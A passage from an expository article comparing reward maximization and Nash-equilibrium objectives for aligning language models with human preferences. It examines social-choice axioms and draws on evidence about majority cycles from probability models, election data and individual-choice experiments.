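These preferences contain no cycle, since response c beats both others and a beats b. They do violate strong stochastic transitivity, because c beats a slightly more often than it beats b. The proof of the Nash bound does not use cycles either, and it assumes that every individual has fixed utilities, which rules out cyclic preferences in any one person. So if the distortion bounds are a good reason to adopt the Nash objective, they are an equally good reason when majority preferences are transitive.

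Their strength as a reason depends on how realistic the worst cases are. In the example, c dominates the sample although the reference model almost never produces it. Developers often sample responses from the reference model, and for that case Gölz and colleagues know of no bound worse than the one without a KL limit. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues whose title describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner", so the exponential bound probably doesn't settle the question.

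A policy with a better worst case can still give a worse result in some cases. In the color example from the previous section, reward maximization chose red and the Nash objective chose blue. If a first choice is worth 1, a second choice 0.5 and a last choice 0, red has an average utility of 0.7 and blue 0.6.

### The axioms for maximal lotteries

The other standard compares voting rules by their properties, or axioms. A rule is Condorcet consistent if it always selects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries, which are Nash policies without a KL penalty, because they are Condorcet consistent, are robust to duplicated options, and satisfy a probabilistic form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. They also cite a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that meets a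 version of the conditions of Arrow's impossibility theorem.

Duplicates matter for language models because a model can write the same answer in many slightly different ways. In one version of the example with three explanations of why the sky is blue, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 55% of the time. If we add an exact copy of C, the long page about sunsets, the copy wins half of its comparisons with C and does as well as C against A and B.

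| Average win rate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of C | 57.5% | 55% | 37.5% |
| Two copies of C | 56.7% | 60% | 41.7% |

If labelers compare every pair equally often, adding a second copy of C switches the reward-maximizing answer from A to B. No one's preferences have changed, but B does better than A against C, and C now counts twice. The Nash policy gives A every time, with or without the copy. In the cyclic version, where A beats C only 30% of the time, adding a second copy of A switches the reward-maximizing answer from B to C. The Nash policy still gives A's text 40% of the time, divided between the two copies.

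The protection covers only exact copies. Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy can change a maximal lottery no matter how close it is to the original. If 51% of people prefer a paraphrase of A to A itself, and the paraphrase does equally well against the rest, it becomes the Condorcet winner and takes all of A's probability. In that case the change is harmless because users still get essentially the same answer.

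Condorcet consistency and the first duplication example are again arguments from poor Bradley-Terry fit. Only when there is no Condorcet winner do the axioms say anything about cycles, and there they say less than the exact probabilities of a Nash policy suggest. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace the win rate t in the game with some function Ψ(t) and ask which functions preserve the axioms. They assume that there are no ties. Condorcet consistency holds exactly when

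- Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2, and
- Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for every t above 1/2.

A learned preference model can therefore get the percentages badly wrong and still lead to the Condorcet winner, as long as it correctly identifies which response the majority prefers in every pair and treats a response as tied with itself.

If there is no Condorcet winner, the natural extension is Smith consistency, which means that only responses in the smallest set whose members beat everything outside it get any probability. Liu and colleagues proved that the usual Nash policy has this property. For functions Ψ that are continuous at 1/2, Shi and colleagues prove that Smith consistency also requires Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2), so that one response's gain is exactly the other's loss. A preference model meets this condition if its estimates of P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) always add up to 1. According to Shi and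 colleagues, several models in use do not guarantee this, including the one in Munos and colleagues' original paper.

Many payoffs satisfy these conditions, and they can lead to different mixtures. One example is the log-odds log(t/(1 − t)), which reduces to a difference in scores when Bradley-Terry holds. Another payoff, which is not continuous, depends only on which response wins. It is also Smith consistent, and in the cyclic version of the sky example its Nash policy gives each response a third of the time, while the usual Nash policy gives them 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. Smith consistency is a reason to mix the responses in a top cycle, but it does not determine the proportions.

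### Minorities, random answers and strength of preference

If 51% of people prefer y₁ to y₂, the Nash policy without a penalty always answers y₁. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticize both objectives for this and add that a shift of two percentage points flips the answer. Munos and colleagues' claim that a Nash policy is less sensitive to the makeup of the population therefore fails in the simplest case, with two responses. A KL penalty softens this jump too, but the near-even split it produces comes from the reference model and would disappear if that model favored y₁.

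The neglect of minorities follows from Condorcet consistency. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can both always choose the Condorcet winner and guarantee each response a probability of at least some fixed fraction of the share of people who rank it first. They also tested the two objectives on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. Against a movie picked at random, the reward-maximizing policy won 77.8% of comparisons and the Nash policy won 77.1%. Both gave zero probability to at least one movie that somebody ranked first. The Nash policy was harder to manipulate. A group that misreported its ranking raised its favorite's probability by an average of 1.2 percentage points under the Nash policy and 6.1 points under reward maximization.

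Under Bradley-Terry, a policy can match a 51–49 split in preferences with a 51–49 split in answers by giving each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). Shi and colleagues call this preference matching. They prove that no smooth function of the win rate, used as the payoff, makes this policy the unique Nash solution for every set of scores. A suitable payoff exists if it may depend on the number of possible responses, but for a language model that number is enormous and unknown. Reward maximization, by contrast, produces exactly this policy when the penalty's weight is 1 and the reference model gives all responses equal probability.

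Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, object that a Nash policy answers at random when there is no Condorcet winner, which is undesirable where users need consistency. Language models usually sample their answers anyway, and random wording does little harm. But random advice on a question that divides people is harder to defend, because two users who ask the same question may get opposite recommendations.

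Average utility does not always favor mixing either. In Condorcet's example with three equal groups, suppose each person's first, second and third choices are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Every response then has an average utility of 0.5, and so does every mixture. The Nash policy may still be fairer, because it gives each group its favorite a third of the time, while a fixed answer always favors the same group.

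The third objection is that win rates ignore how much people care. Gölz and colleagues use this to prove that no method can beat D(η) with one label per person. Suppose η = 4.6 and 2.3% of people give one response a utility of 1 and all others 0, while everyone else gives that response 0 and all others 0.01. Every pair of responses then splits 50–50, even though that response has 2.3 times the average utility of any other. The labels would look the same whichever response had the higher average, so no method can find it. The Nash objective is as good as any other method in the worst case, but only because the data limit every method.

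Better data would help more than a different objective here. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the types of people in the population and their proportions. A developer could then optimize average utility directly, or a measure that favors equality. They also suggest that the time a labeler takes to answer may indicate how strong the preference is.

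### Other ways to handle disagreement

Kim and colleagues aim for proportionality instead of winning comparisons, so a response that 40% of people rank first should get about 40% of the probability. Win rates do not fully determine these shares. Every pair splits evenly if half of people rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, but also if all six rankings are equally common. Nobody ranks B first in the first population, while a third of people do in the second.

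Win rates do put an upper limit on the share of people who rank a response y first, though. Those people all prefer y to each alternative, so their share cannot exceed y's lowest win rate, u(y). The method gives each response a probability proportional to u(y). In the color example, the lowest win rates are 60% for blue, 40% for red and 0% for green, so the policy answers blue 60% of the time and red 40%. This matches the shares of people who rank each color first.

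The match is not always this close. In the population split evenly between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, all three limits are 50%, so each response gets a third, even B, which nobody ranks first. Kim and colleagues prove that with M possible responses, no method that uses only win rates can guarantee every response more than 2/M of its proper share in all populations. A language model has so many possible responses that 2/M is close to zero.

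A proportional policy also wins fewer comparisons. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on the favorite colors of 1,000 simulated people, who chose among ten colors. Their policy beat the original model in 62% of comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which pursues the reward-maximizing objective without a separate reward model, beat it in 86%. The color that fared worst relative to its share of first choices got 9% of that share under their method and essentially nothing under DPO. An adjustable version of their method weights each response by u(y) · exp(k · u(y)). As k grows, the policy moves from proportionality toward always giving the response with the highest u(y), which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

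Pásztor and colleagues keep the game but let the players move in turn, as in the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of competition. A policy called the Leader writes a response y, and a second policy, the Follower, reads it and tries to write a better one, y′. Training looks for the Leader π and Follower ω that solve

max_π min_ω E[P(y ≻ y′)] + τ_F · KL(ω ‖ ω_ref) − τ_L · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from π, y′ comes from ω after it has seen y, and each player has its own reference model and penalty weight. Because the Follower sees the actual response, the Leader gains nothing by randomizing. Without penalties, it can always give the response whose worst matchup is least bad. This is the response with the highest u(y), so the Leader gives the same answer as the method of Kim and colleagues when k is very large. In the cyclic sky example the answer is B, the safest of the three.

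The Follower is useful when a user asks for another try. Suppose three equal groups have cyclic majorities, and a user's favorite response is A. Two independent draws from the Nash policy include A 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. If the Leader starts at random and the Follower revises each response in turn, the chance of including A is 67% with two responses and 100% with three, because each revision moves one step around the cycle. This advantage depends on cycles. When there is a Condorcet winner, the Leader gives it and an unpenalized Follower can only repeat it, so a user in the minority gets the same answer again.

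A more direct response to disagreement is to train a different policy for each group. If developers know which of Condorcet's three groups a user belongs to, they can train on that group's preferences alone. Each group has a consistent ranking, so the cycle disappears and both objectives favor the group's first choice. If users assign utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 to their first, second and third choices, average utility rises from 0.5 to 1, which no single policy can achieve. If labelers disagree because some prefer a short answer for a child and others a full one for a teacher, stating in the prompt who is asking also removes the conflict.

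Halpern and colleagues survey several ways of doing this. Some methods sort labelers into groups and fit a reward model to each group. Others describe each user by a few numbers, estimated from a handful of that user's choices, because no one supplies enough labels for a separate model. A third approach fits a small collection of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the population's win rates, without sorting anyone into groups. Such a collection can represent a majority cycle even though each model in it is transitive, so cyclic majorities do not by themselves require developers to stop using scores.

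Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and they cite calls to limit it. Personalization also removes only the cycles that come from combining different people's preferences. If one person's own choices form a cycle, training a model on that person's labels alone doesn't remove it.

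## How often majorities form cycles in probability models and in elections

Condorcet's three groups show that people with consistent rankings can form a cyclic majority, but the example works only because three of the six possible rankings are equally common and nobody holds the other three. To estimate how often cycles occur, some researchers assume a distribution of rankings and calculate the chance of a cycle, while others count cycles in records of real votes. For three options and many voters, the standard calculation gives a chance of about 9%. The largest survey of national elections found cycles in 0.06% of triples.

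### Impartial culture

The standard assumption is impartial culture, under which each voter independently picks one of the possible rankings with equal probability. Three options have six rankings, so three voters can produce 6³ = 216 combinations. A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A requires at least two votes for each result, or six in all. Each voter can support at most two of these results, so the total reaches six only if one voter ranks the options ABC, another BCA and the third CAB. There are six ways to assign those rankings to three voters, and another six for the cycle in the opposite direction. The chance of a cycle is therefore 12/216, or 5.6%.

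With many voters it rises to about 8.8%. The three margins (A over B, B over C and C over A) then follow a normal distribution, and Liu and colleagues calculate covariances that give each pair of margins a correlation of −1/3. The correlation is negative because a voter who supports two of the results cannot support the third. The chance that all three margins are positive is

1/8 + 3 · arcsin(−1/3) / (4π) ≈ 4.4%,

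and the opposite cycle doubles it. If the margins were independent, the result would be 25%, the same as for labelers who choose at random on every pair. So even when rankings are completely random, the fact that each person has one removes about two thirds of the cycles.

A related model treats every division of the electorate among the six rankings as equally likely. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives a 1/16 chance of a cycle in this case. Liu and colleagues get about 6% by simulation and conclude that cycles are not rare even with three responses. But this figure depends on the assumed distribution, and no one has shown that labelers' rankings follow it.

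Cycles can be more common than under impartial culture, although the voting theorist William Gehrlein argued that impartial culture was the worst case. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives*, proves that a Condorcet winner is least likely when voters draw only from the rotations of a single ranking, as in Condorcet's example. With three voters and three options, this produces a cycle 22% of the time, and a cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of voters grows. At the other extreme, cycles are impossible if all voters have the same ranking.

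### What happens with many responses

A language model can write far more than three responses to a prompt, and Liu and colleagues prove theorems about what happens as the number of responses n grows. They use the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight λ. A labeler builds a ranking from the top down, each time drawing one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. When all the weights are equal, this is the impartial culture model.

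If there are at least three labelers and all weights stay within fixed bounds, the chance of at least one majority cycle among n responses is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Liu and colleagues prove this by splitting the responses into separate groups of three. Orders within different groups are independent, and each group has at least a fixed chance p > 0 of containing a cycle. The chance that no group contains one is therefore at most (1 − p)^⌊n/3⌋, which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

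Their other theorem says that, apart from logarithmic factors, the chance of a Condorcet winner among m labelers falls as

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉).

Sauermann had proved this rate under impartial culture for odd numbers of voters. A rough count explains the exponent. With three labelers, a response is the Condorcet winner if no other response is above it in two of the three rankings. If it lies a fraction u of the way down each ranking, about n·u² responses are above it in any given two, so u can't be much larger than 1/√n. A given response ranks that high with all three labelers with probability about n^(−3/2), and multiplying by the n responses gives n^(−1/2). With m labelers, ⌈m/2⌉ of them are enough to prevent a win, so the limit on u is about n^(−1/⌈m/2⌉), and the same steps give the general formula. For three labelers under impartial culture, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists is about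 2.78/√n, or 28% with 100 responses and 3% with 10,000.

### What the theorems imply for fine-tuning

"As n grows" may mean a few dozen responses or hundreds of millions, depending on the constants. We can use the explicit bounds in the proofs to calculate how many responses guarantee at least a one-half probability of a cycle.

| Labelers | Largest weight ÷ smallest | Upper bound on the chance of no cycle | Responses needed |
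|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 (impartial culture) | (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋ | 39 |
| 4 | 1 (impartial culture) | (2303/2304)^⌊n/4⌋ | about 6,400 |
| 3 | 2 | (1 − 1/24³)^⌊n/3⌋ | about 29,000 |
| 3 | 10 | (1 − 1/600³)^⌊n/3⌋ | about 450 million |

The bound with 2303/2304 applies only to four labelers under impartial culture. A majority of four is three, so a cycle of three responses would need nine votes, but four consistent labelers can supply only eight. The proof therefore has to use cycles of four responses, which are much rarer.

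With bounds this large, the theorem guarantees very little at realistic numbers of responses once some responses are clearly better than others. Cycles may still be common, because the proof counts only separate groups of responses and leaves out every other combination. With four labelers, for example, 17 responses contain 2,380 different sets of four, so under impartial culture they contain one cycle of four on average.

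The more serious problem is that the cycles appear only in the majorities of the m labelers who happen to be drawn, while the preference function for the whole population has none. Under the Luce model, a randomly drawn labeler prefers response i to response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ). This is the Bradley-Terry model with scores log λ, so a reward model can represent the population's preference function perfectly. If three responses have weights 4, 2 and 1, the majorities of three labelers form a cycle 2.5% of the time, but those of 101 labelers do so less than once in a thousand.

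Liu and colleagues define preferences as the shares among the m labelers, and their theorems are correct under that definition. If only those few people matter, the cycles are real. But a developer usually wants a model that suits a much larger population, of which the labelers are a sample. In that case the theorems describe sampling error and give no evidence of cycles in the preference function.

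The near certainty of a cycle also matters less for the trained policy than it may seem, since a cycle below a Condorcet winner does not affect an unpenalized Nash policy. The more relevant theorem is the one about Condorcet winners, which requires the weights to stay within fixed bounds. Liu and colleagues checked it by simulation with 3 to 6 labelers and 100 to 400 responses, with a million runs per setting. One response had a higher weight than the rest, but never more than 1.65 times as high, so a labeler would choose it over any given rival at most 62% of the time. The simulations matched the predicted rate for Condorcet winners but did not measure how often cycles occur.

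A Condorcet winner is more likely when one response is a stronger favorite. With 100 responses and three labelers, a response with 50 times the weight of each of the others is the Condorcet winner about 90% of the time. A labeler would choose that response over any one of the others 98% of the time, which is plausible if, for example, the others all contain the same factual error.

### Records of real votes

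In 2014, Van Deemen reviewed the evidence in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* and called the matter "still unsettled". Liu and colleagues cite Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting in a Large Electorate*, as evidence that cycles occur in real data. That paper found a cycle in a poll on whom Danes wanted as prime minister. Its abstract presents the poll as an exception, because earlier research had found few real examples and none in a large electorate.

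Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*. In these surveys, 424,413 people rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking and compared every pair of parties or candidates. All 212 parliamentary elections had a Condorcet winner, as did 40 of the 41 presidential elections. The exception was Peru in 2011, and that cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for underrepresented groups of voters. Four other elections had a cycle among parties or candidates below the winner. Of 8,099 triples, 5 were cyclic, whereas impartial culture predicts about 710.

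Barbaro and Kurella cite a study by Desai and Kalandrakis, which found that most of 196 parliamentary elections had no party that strictly beat all the others, but every election had at least one party that lost to none. An unbeaten party rules out a cycle at the top, so this too is evidence against the kind of cycle that matters for a Nash policy.

Actual ballots give similar results. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, compiled elections in which voters ranked the candidates.

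| Elections | Number | Average candidates | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 5 | 2 |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 7 | 14 |
| Australian states and cities | 328 | 6 | 0 |

The overall rate is 0.8%. For a large electorate under impartial culture, it would be about 25% with five candidates and 37% with seven.

Todd and Volić give full vote margins for the two American cases, so we can work out what each training objective would choose if the ballots were labels and there were no KL penalty. By the earlier rule, each candidate in a three-way cycle has a Nash probability proportional to the margin between the other two. For the Borda scores, a ballot that ranks neither candidate in a pair counts as half a vote for each.

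| Election | Cycle, with margins in votes | Highest Borda score | Nash policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland school board, 2022 | Hutchinson over Resnick (299), Resnick over Manigo (557), Manigo over Hutchinson (46) | Resnick | Hutchinson 62%, Manigo 33%, Resnick 5% |
| Minneapolis council, 2021 | Arab over Gordon (225), Gordon over Worlobah (73), Worlobah over Arab (15) | Arab | Worlobah 72%, Arab 23%, Gordon 5% |

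In Oakland, reward maximization would always choose the candidate that the Nash policy chooses least often, so a cycle at the top can make a large difference. However, the margins are small. The largest in the Minneapolis cycle is about 2% of roughly 10,000 voters. If a reference model gave the three Minneapolis leaders equal probability and the Nash objective had a KL penalty with τ = 0.1, each leader's probability would stay within about one percentage point of a third.

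Barbaro and Kurella also report that 93.4% of Borda winners were Condorcet winners. Reward maximization with equal numbers of labels on every pair and no penalty picks the Borda winner, so on these data it would disagree with the Nash objective in about one election in 15. Those disagreements would come from the poor fit of Bradley-Terry, as in the three-color example, and almost none would involve a cycle.

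Condorcet winners are less common in smaller groups. Todd and Volić also analyzed 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, and only 74% had a Condorcet winner. The polls with a winner had an average of 33 ballots and 9 options. A poll can lack a winner without having a cycle, because two options can easily tie when few people vote. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* reports an analysis by Andrew Myers, who runs the service, in which 83% of nonpolitical polls with at least 10 votes had a Condorcet winner, compared with 98.8% of those with at least 300. The increase is what one would expect if ties and sampling error caused many of the missing winners, though large polls may differ from small ones in other ways.

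The frequency of cycles also varies with what is being ranked. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a wider range of sets of rankings, including Formula 1 and Tour de France results. In about 6% of these sets, every option lost to at least one other, but among sets that ranked cities, this happened in 35%.

### Why shared dimensions make cycles rare

Voters' rankings are far from random. In many elections people roughly agree on which parties are on the left and which are on the right, and they prefer parties closer to their own position. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be put in a line so that each person likes options less the further they are from his or her favorite in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that such preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner.

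The proof uses the median voter, whose favorite, M, is in the middle when all the voters' favorites are lined up. Against any option to its left, M gets the votes of the median voter and everyone whose favorite is further right, which is a majority if the number of voters is odd. The same reasoning works for options to its right, so M beats every other option. The argument also applies to any three options taken by themselves, so the options below M can't form a cycle either.

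Among three options in a line, no one with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. In Condorcet's example each option comes last in one of the three groups, so no line fits. But real preferences need to be single-peaked only on average. Suppose B is between A and C, a share b of people rank B last, and preferences are otherwise as random as possible. B then beats each of the others with a share of

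¾ · (1 − b).

Under impartial culture, b is one third, and B ties with both other alternatives. If b falls to 20%, B beats each of them 60% to 40%, and a cycle in a large electorate becomes very unlikely.

The Dutch election of 2017 was the closest three-way contest that Barbaro and Kurella found. In the survey, the centrist D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both narrow results would create a cycle, but only people who rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last contribute to both reversals. They made up about 5% of the sample, and fewer than 20% ranked D66 last.

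A single dimension cannot fully explain why cycles are so rare, because Barbaro and Kurella found that voters' ratings needed two dimensions in 34% of elections and three in 49%. With two or more dimensions, the theoretical guarantee holds only if people's ideal positions are arranged symmetrically around a center, which is unlikely. The rarity of cycles therefore depends on how voters and parties are actually distributed, and it may not carry over to other subjects.

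### Whether responses resemble candidates

Some features of language model responses should make cycles even rarer than in elections. Most people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one and a clear answer to a confused one. Sauermann makes a similar point about friends choosing a holiday rental from a long list. Impartial culture predicts that they will almost never find one that a majority prefers to every other, but in practice some rentals are simply better. When people disagree about responses, their preferences may still be close to single-peaked. If several explanations of why the sky is blue differ only in length, most readers probably have an ideal length and like an explanation less the further it is from that.

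The number of possible responses, however, is a reason to expect more cycles, because a language model can vary length, tone and detail almost continuously. Suppose responses differ in length and formality, and three equal groups of users have ideals that form a triangle when plotted on those two dimensions. Each group prefers responses closer to its ideal. Then every response loses to some other by two to one, because some point on the line between two of the ideals is closer to both of them. Three candidates in an election might not form a cycle under such preferences, but training a policy to beat its opponent would search for responses that defeat the opponent's. If users' ideals are spread almost evenly around a center, responses near the center lose only by small margins.

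Training can also make close contests more common. As a policy improves, it stops producing obviously bad responses, and the remaining ones may be similar in quality. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that under impartial culture a cycle becomes much more likely when every pair is nearly tied. For three options the chance approaches 25%, because all eight combinations of pairwise results become equally likely and two of them are cycles. These cycles have small margins, so the choice between the responses matters little to most people.

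Election records can't show how often individuals have cyclic preferences, because voters can't express a cycle in a ranked ballot or a set of ratings.

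## Experiments on whether individual people choose in cycles

Laboratory experiments can detect cycles in one person's choices because participants compare two options at a time instead of ranking them all. Most of these experiments use gambles for small sums of money. Munos and colleagues cite this literature when they argue that preferences may be non-transitive. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) cites two of the experiments as documented cases of intransitive human judgment. Cycles appear in the results, but after more than fifty years researchers still disagree about how many are just errors.

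### Tversky's gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky designed five gambles to make people choose in a cycle. Each pays its prize if a spinner stops on the black part of a disc.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

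In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) showed participants each gamble's prize as a number but its chance of winning only as the black area of a disc. A 25-cent difference in the prize was obvious, while a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning was easy to overlook. He expected some people to choose between neighboring gambles by the prize, and between a and e by the chance of winning. These people would prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

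Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who leaned toward this pattern in a short preliminary session. Over five weekly sessions, each of them compared all ten pairs of gambles 20 times, with unrelated gambles mixed in to make earlier answers hard to remember. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and by Tversky's test five of the violations were too large to attribute to chance.

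Tversky had screened out ten other students, so six out of eight can't be taken as the rate for people in general. If all ten would have chosen consistently, the rate is six out of 18. Tversky wrote that he wanted to know whether he could produce reliable cycles, not whether preferences are transitive in general, and he listed seven earlier studies that had found no significant violation. The pattern was also less common when he changed the spacing of the gambles. Among 36 other students, 13 showed it with these gambles, 6 when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning, and 8 when he cut the steps in the prize to 10 cents.

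In a second experiment, Tversky asked people to choose between college applicants described by percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He again selected his participants, taking 15 out of 36, and adjusted the profiles to the size of difference that each person tended to ignore. Their choices formed cycles in 31% of triples, compared with the 20% he expected from transitive preferences with random error.

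His explanation is that people compare options one attribute at a time and ignore small differences on an attribute until they add up. In his general model, a person prefers x to y when

Σᵢ φᵢ(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)) > 0,

where uᵢ(x) is the value of x on attribute i, and φᵢ converts a difference on that attribute into an advantage or disadvantage. If every φᵢ is linear, the sum is simply the score of x minus the score of y, and preferences are transitive. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes this is the only transitive case. Someone who gives small differences less than proportional weight will therefore cycle on some set of options, though the theorem doesn't say how often such sets come up.

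### People who switch between rankings

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) challenged this evidence with the example of an adviser who always meets her student at the nearest of three places. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so the places' order by distance changes from day to day, as the order of preference changes from voter to voter in Condorcet's example. Over many meetings, her choices form a cycle in which she picks each place over the next two-thirds of the time, although her preferences are transitive on any given day.

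Their alternative to weak stochastic transitivity is a mixture model, in which a person draws a ranking at random for each choice. P(x ≻ y) is then the total probability of the rankings that put x above y. No ranking can put x above y, y above z and z above x all at once, so at most two of the three hold for any draw. Averaging over draws gives the triangle inequality:

P(x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ z) + P(z ≻ x) ≤ 2.

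With five or fewer options, choice rates fit some mixture of rankings if and only if every triple satisfies this inequality in both directions around the loop. The adviser's rates add up to exactly 2. If a person chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and C over A 30% of the time, the rates add up to 2.1. No mixture of rankings can produce that total, even though these rates satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

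Six of Tversky's eight participants exceeded the limit, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. The first participant, for example, exceeded it in six of the ten triples, but by at most 0.15, which is within sampling error for 20 choices per pair. Regenwetter and colleagues also point to a 1985 paper in which Iverson and Falmagne repeated Tversky's test with the correct statistical distribution and found only one significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter's team found over 600 citations of Tversky in the previous 20 years and fewer than 25 of the 1985 paper.

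They then ran a new experiment with 18 students and no screening. It used Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, a second set of gambles with equal expected values, and a third with prizes such as coffee and movie rentals. Each student compared every pair 20 times. Two of the 54 data sets violated the triangle inequalities significantly, about what chance would produce at a 5% threshold. However, both came from the same student and had p-values below 0.01, so that student's violations may be real.

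The mixture model matters less for fine-tuning than for psychology, because both training objectives use only win rates, and the adviser's win rates are cyclic. Weak stochastic transitivity is therefore the relevant condition, and the correction to Tversky that matters here is Iverson and Falmagne's.

The triangle inequality can also give the wrong answer about whether a person's true preferences are transitive. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) gives an example of someone who always prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and X to Z, but errs on 10%, 10% and 30% of those comparisons. The rates of choosing X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X then add up to 2.1, which violates the inequality's limit of 2 even though the person's preferences are never cyclic. In another example, a person's preferences form one cycle a third of the time, the opposite cycle a third of the time,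 and a ranking the rest. The two cycles cancel out in the choice rates, which pass both tests.

### How many cycles noise alone produces

Suppose a person's true ranking is A, B, C, and the person judges each pair separately, choosing the better option with probability q. A cycle can arise in two ways. In one, the person gets A against B and B against C right but A against C wrong, with probability q²(1 − q). In the other, the person gets the first two wrong and the last one right, with probability q(1 − q)². Together,

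q²(1 − q) + q(1 − q)² = q(1 − q).

At 90% accuracy, 9% of triples are cyclic. At 70% accuracy it is 21%, and for coin flips 25%.

The formula assumes a fixed ranking, independent errors and equal accuracy on all three pairs. Equal accuracy is the least plausible of these assumptions, because A against C is usually the easiest comparison. If people are 70% accurate on the neighboring pairs and Bradley-Terry holds, they are 84% accurate on A against C, and the cycle rate falls to 15%. If A against C is the hardest comparison, the rate can be well above the formula's value. For example, someone who always gets the neighboring pairs right and guesses on A against C will cycle half the time. Random error can't produce cycles more than 25% of the time as long as people judge A against C at least as accurately as the harder of the other two pairs. If people remember earlier answers and try to be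 consistent, their errors are no longer independent and they will produce fewer cycles. Someone who draws a new ranking for each choice, as in the mixture model, can cycle up to a third of the time.

With one judgment per pair, a 21% cycle rate could mean that everyone has a ranking and is 70% accurate, or that 21% of people have cyclic preferences and make no errors. Repeated judgments can distinguish these cases. Under the same assumptions, a person with accuracy q who judges the same pair twice gives different answers with probability 2q(1 − q), so if noise causes all the cycles, the cycle rate is exactly half the reversal rate. Cyclic preferences also make the same cycle more likely to recur. At 80% accuracy, a person with cyclic preferences produces the same cycle twice in a row 26% of the time, compared with 1.7% for a person with a true ranking.

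### Experiments with repeated choices

Cycles at first looked rare when experimenters asked people to make the same choices more than once. In *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009) estimated error rates from how often people reversed a repeated choice. Few people repeated a cyclic pattern, and Birnbaum and Schmidt concluded that every participant might have had transitive preferences.

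Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found many more cycles by designing gambles around a mathematical paradox. One of their triples, with three equally likely prizes in pounds for each gamble, was

- X: 15, 15, 3
- Y: 10, 10, 10
- Z: 27, 5, 5

If the gambles are independent, X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. A person who always picks the likelier winner will therefore choose in a cycle. In the experiment, 100 students at the University of Warwick judged every pair in 11 triples twice. One triple was a more conventional control, and 6% of the answers to it were cyclic, compared with an average of 26.5% for the other ten.

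The students gave the same answer to a repeated pair 68.1% of the time, a reversal rate of 31.9%. By the formula, noise alone would then make about 16% of triples cyclic. Students repeated the same cycle in 11.7% of cases, compared with the 1.7% that noise would produce at an accuracy of about 80%. Unequal accuracy could account for part of the gap, but a sevenfold difference is hard to explain by error.

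Most of the cycles ran in the opposite direction to the paradox. In the triple above, 71.5% of choices favored Y over X, 64.5% favored Z over Y, and 73% favored X over Z, so the preference function is cyclic. This triple was the most extreme, and Butler and Pogrebna included it after 19 of 27 people in a pilot study had cycled on it.

The students also ranked all three gambles at once, which gives an independent check on what each training objective would choose. By the rule for three-way cycles, the Nash policy without a penalty would choose Y 39% of the time, Z 36% and X 25%. Reward maximization would always choose Y, which has the highest Borda score. The students ranked Y first 48.5% of the time, X 34% and Z 17.5%. Reward maximization would therefore pick their most common first choice, while the Nash policy would choose Z about twice as often as they ranked it first. The share who ranked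 Y first is higher than the 35.5% who chose Y over Z. This can't happen if people hold fixed rankings, so seeing the third gamble must have changed how they judged the other two.

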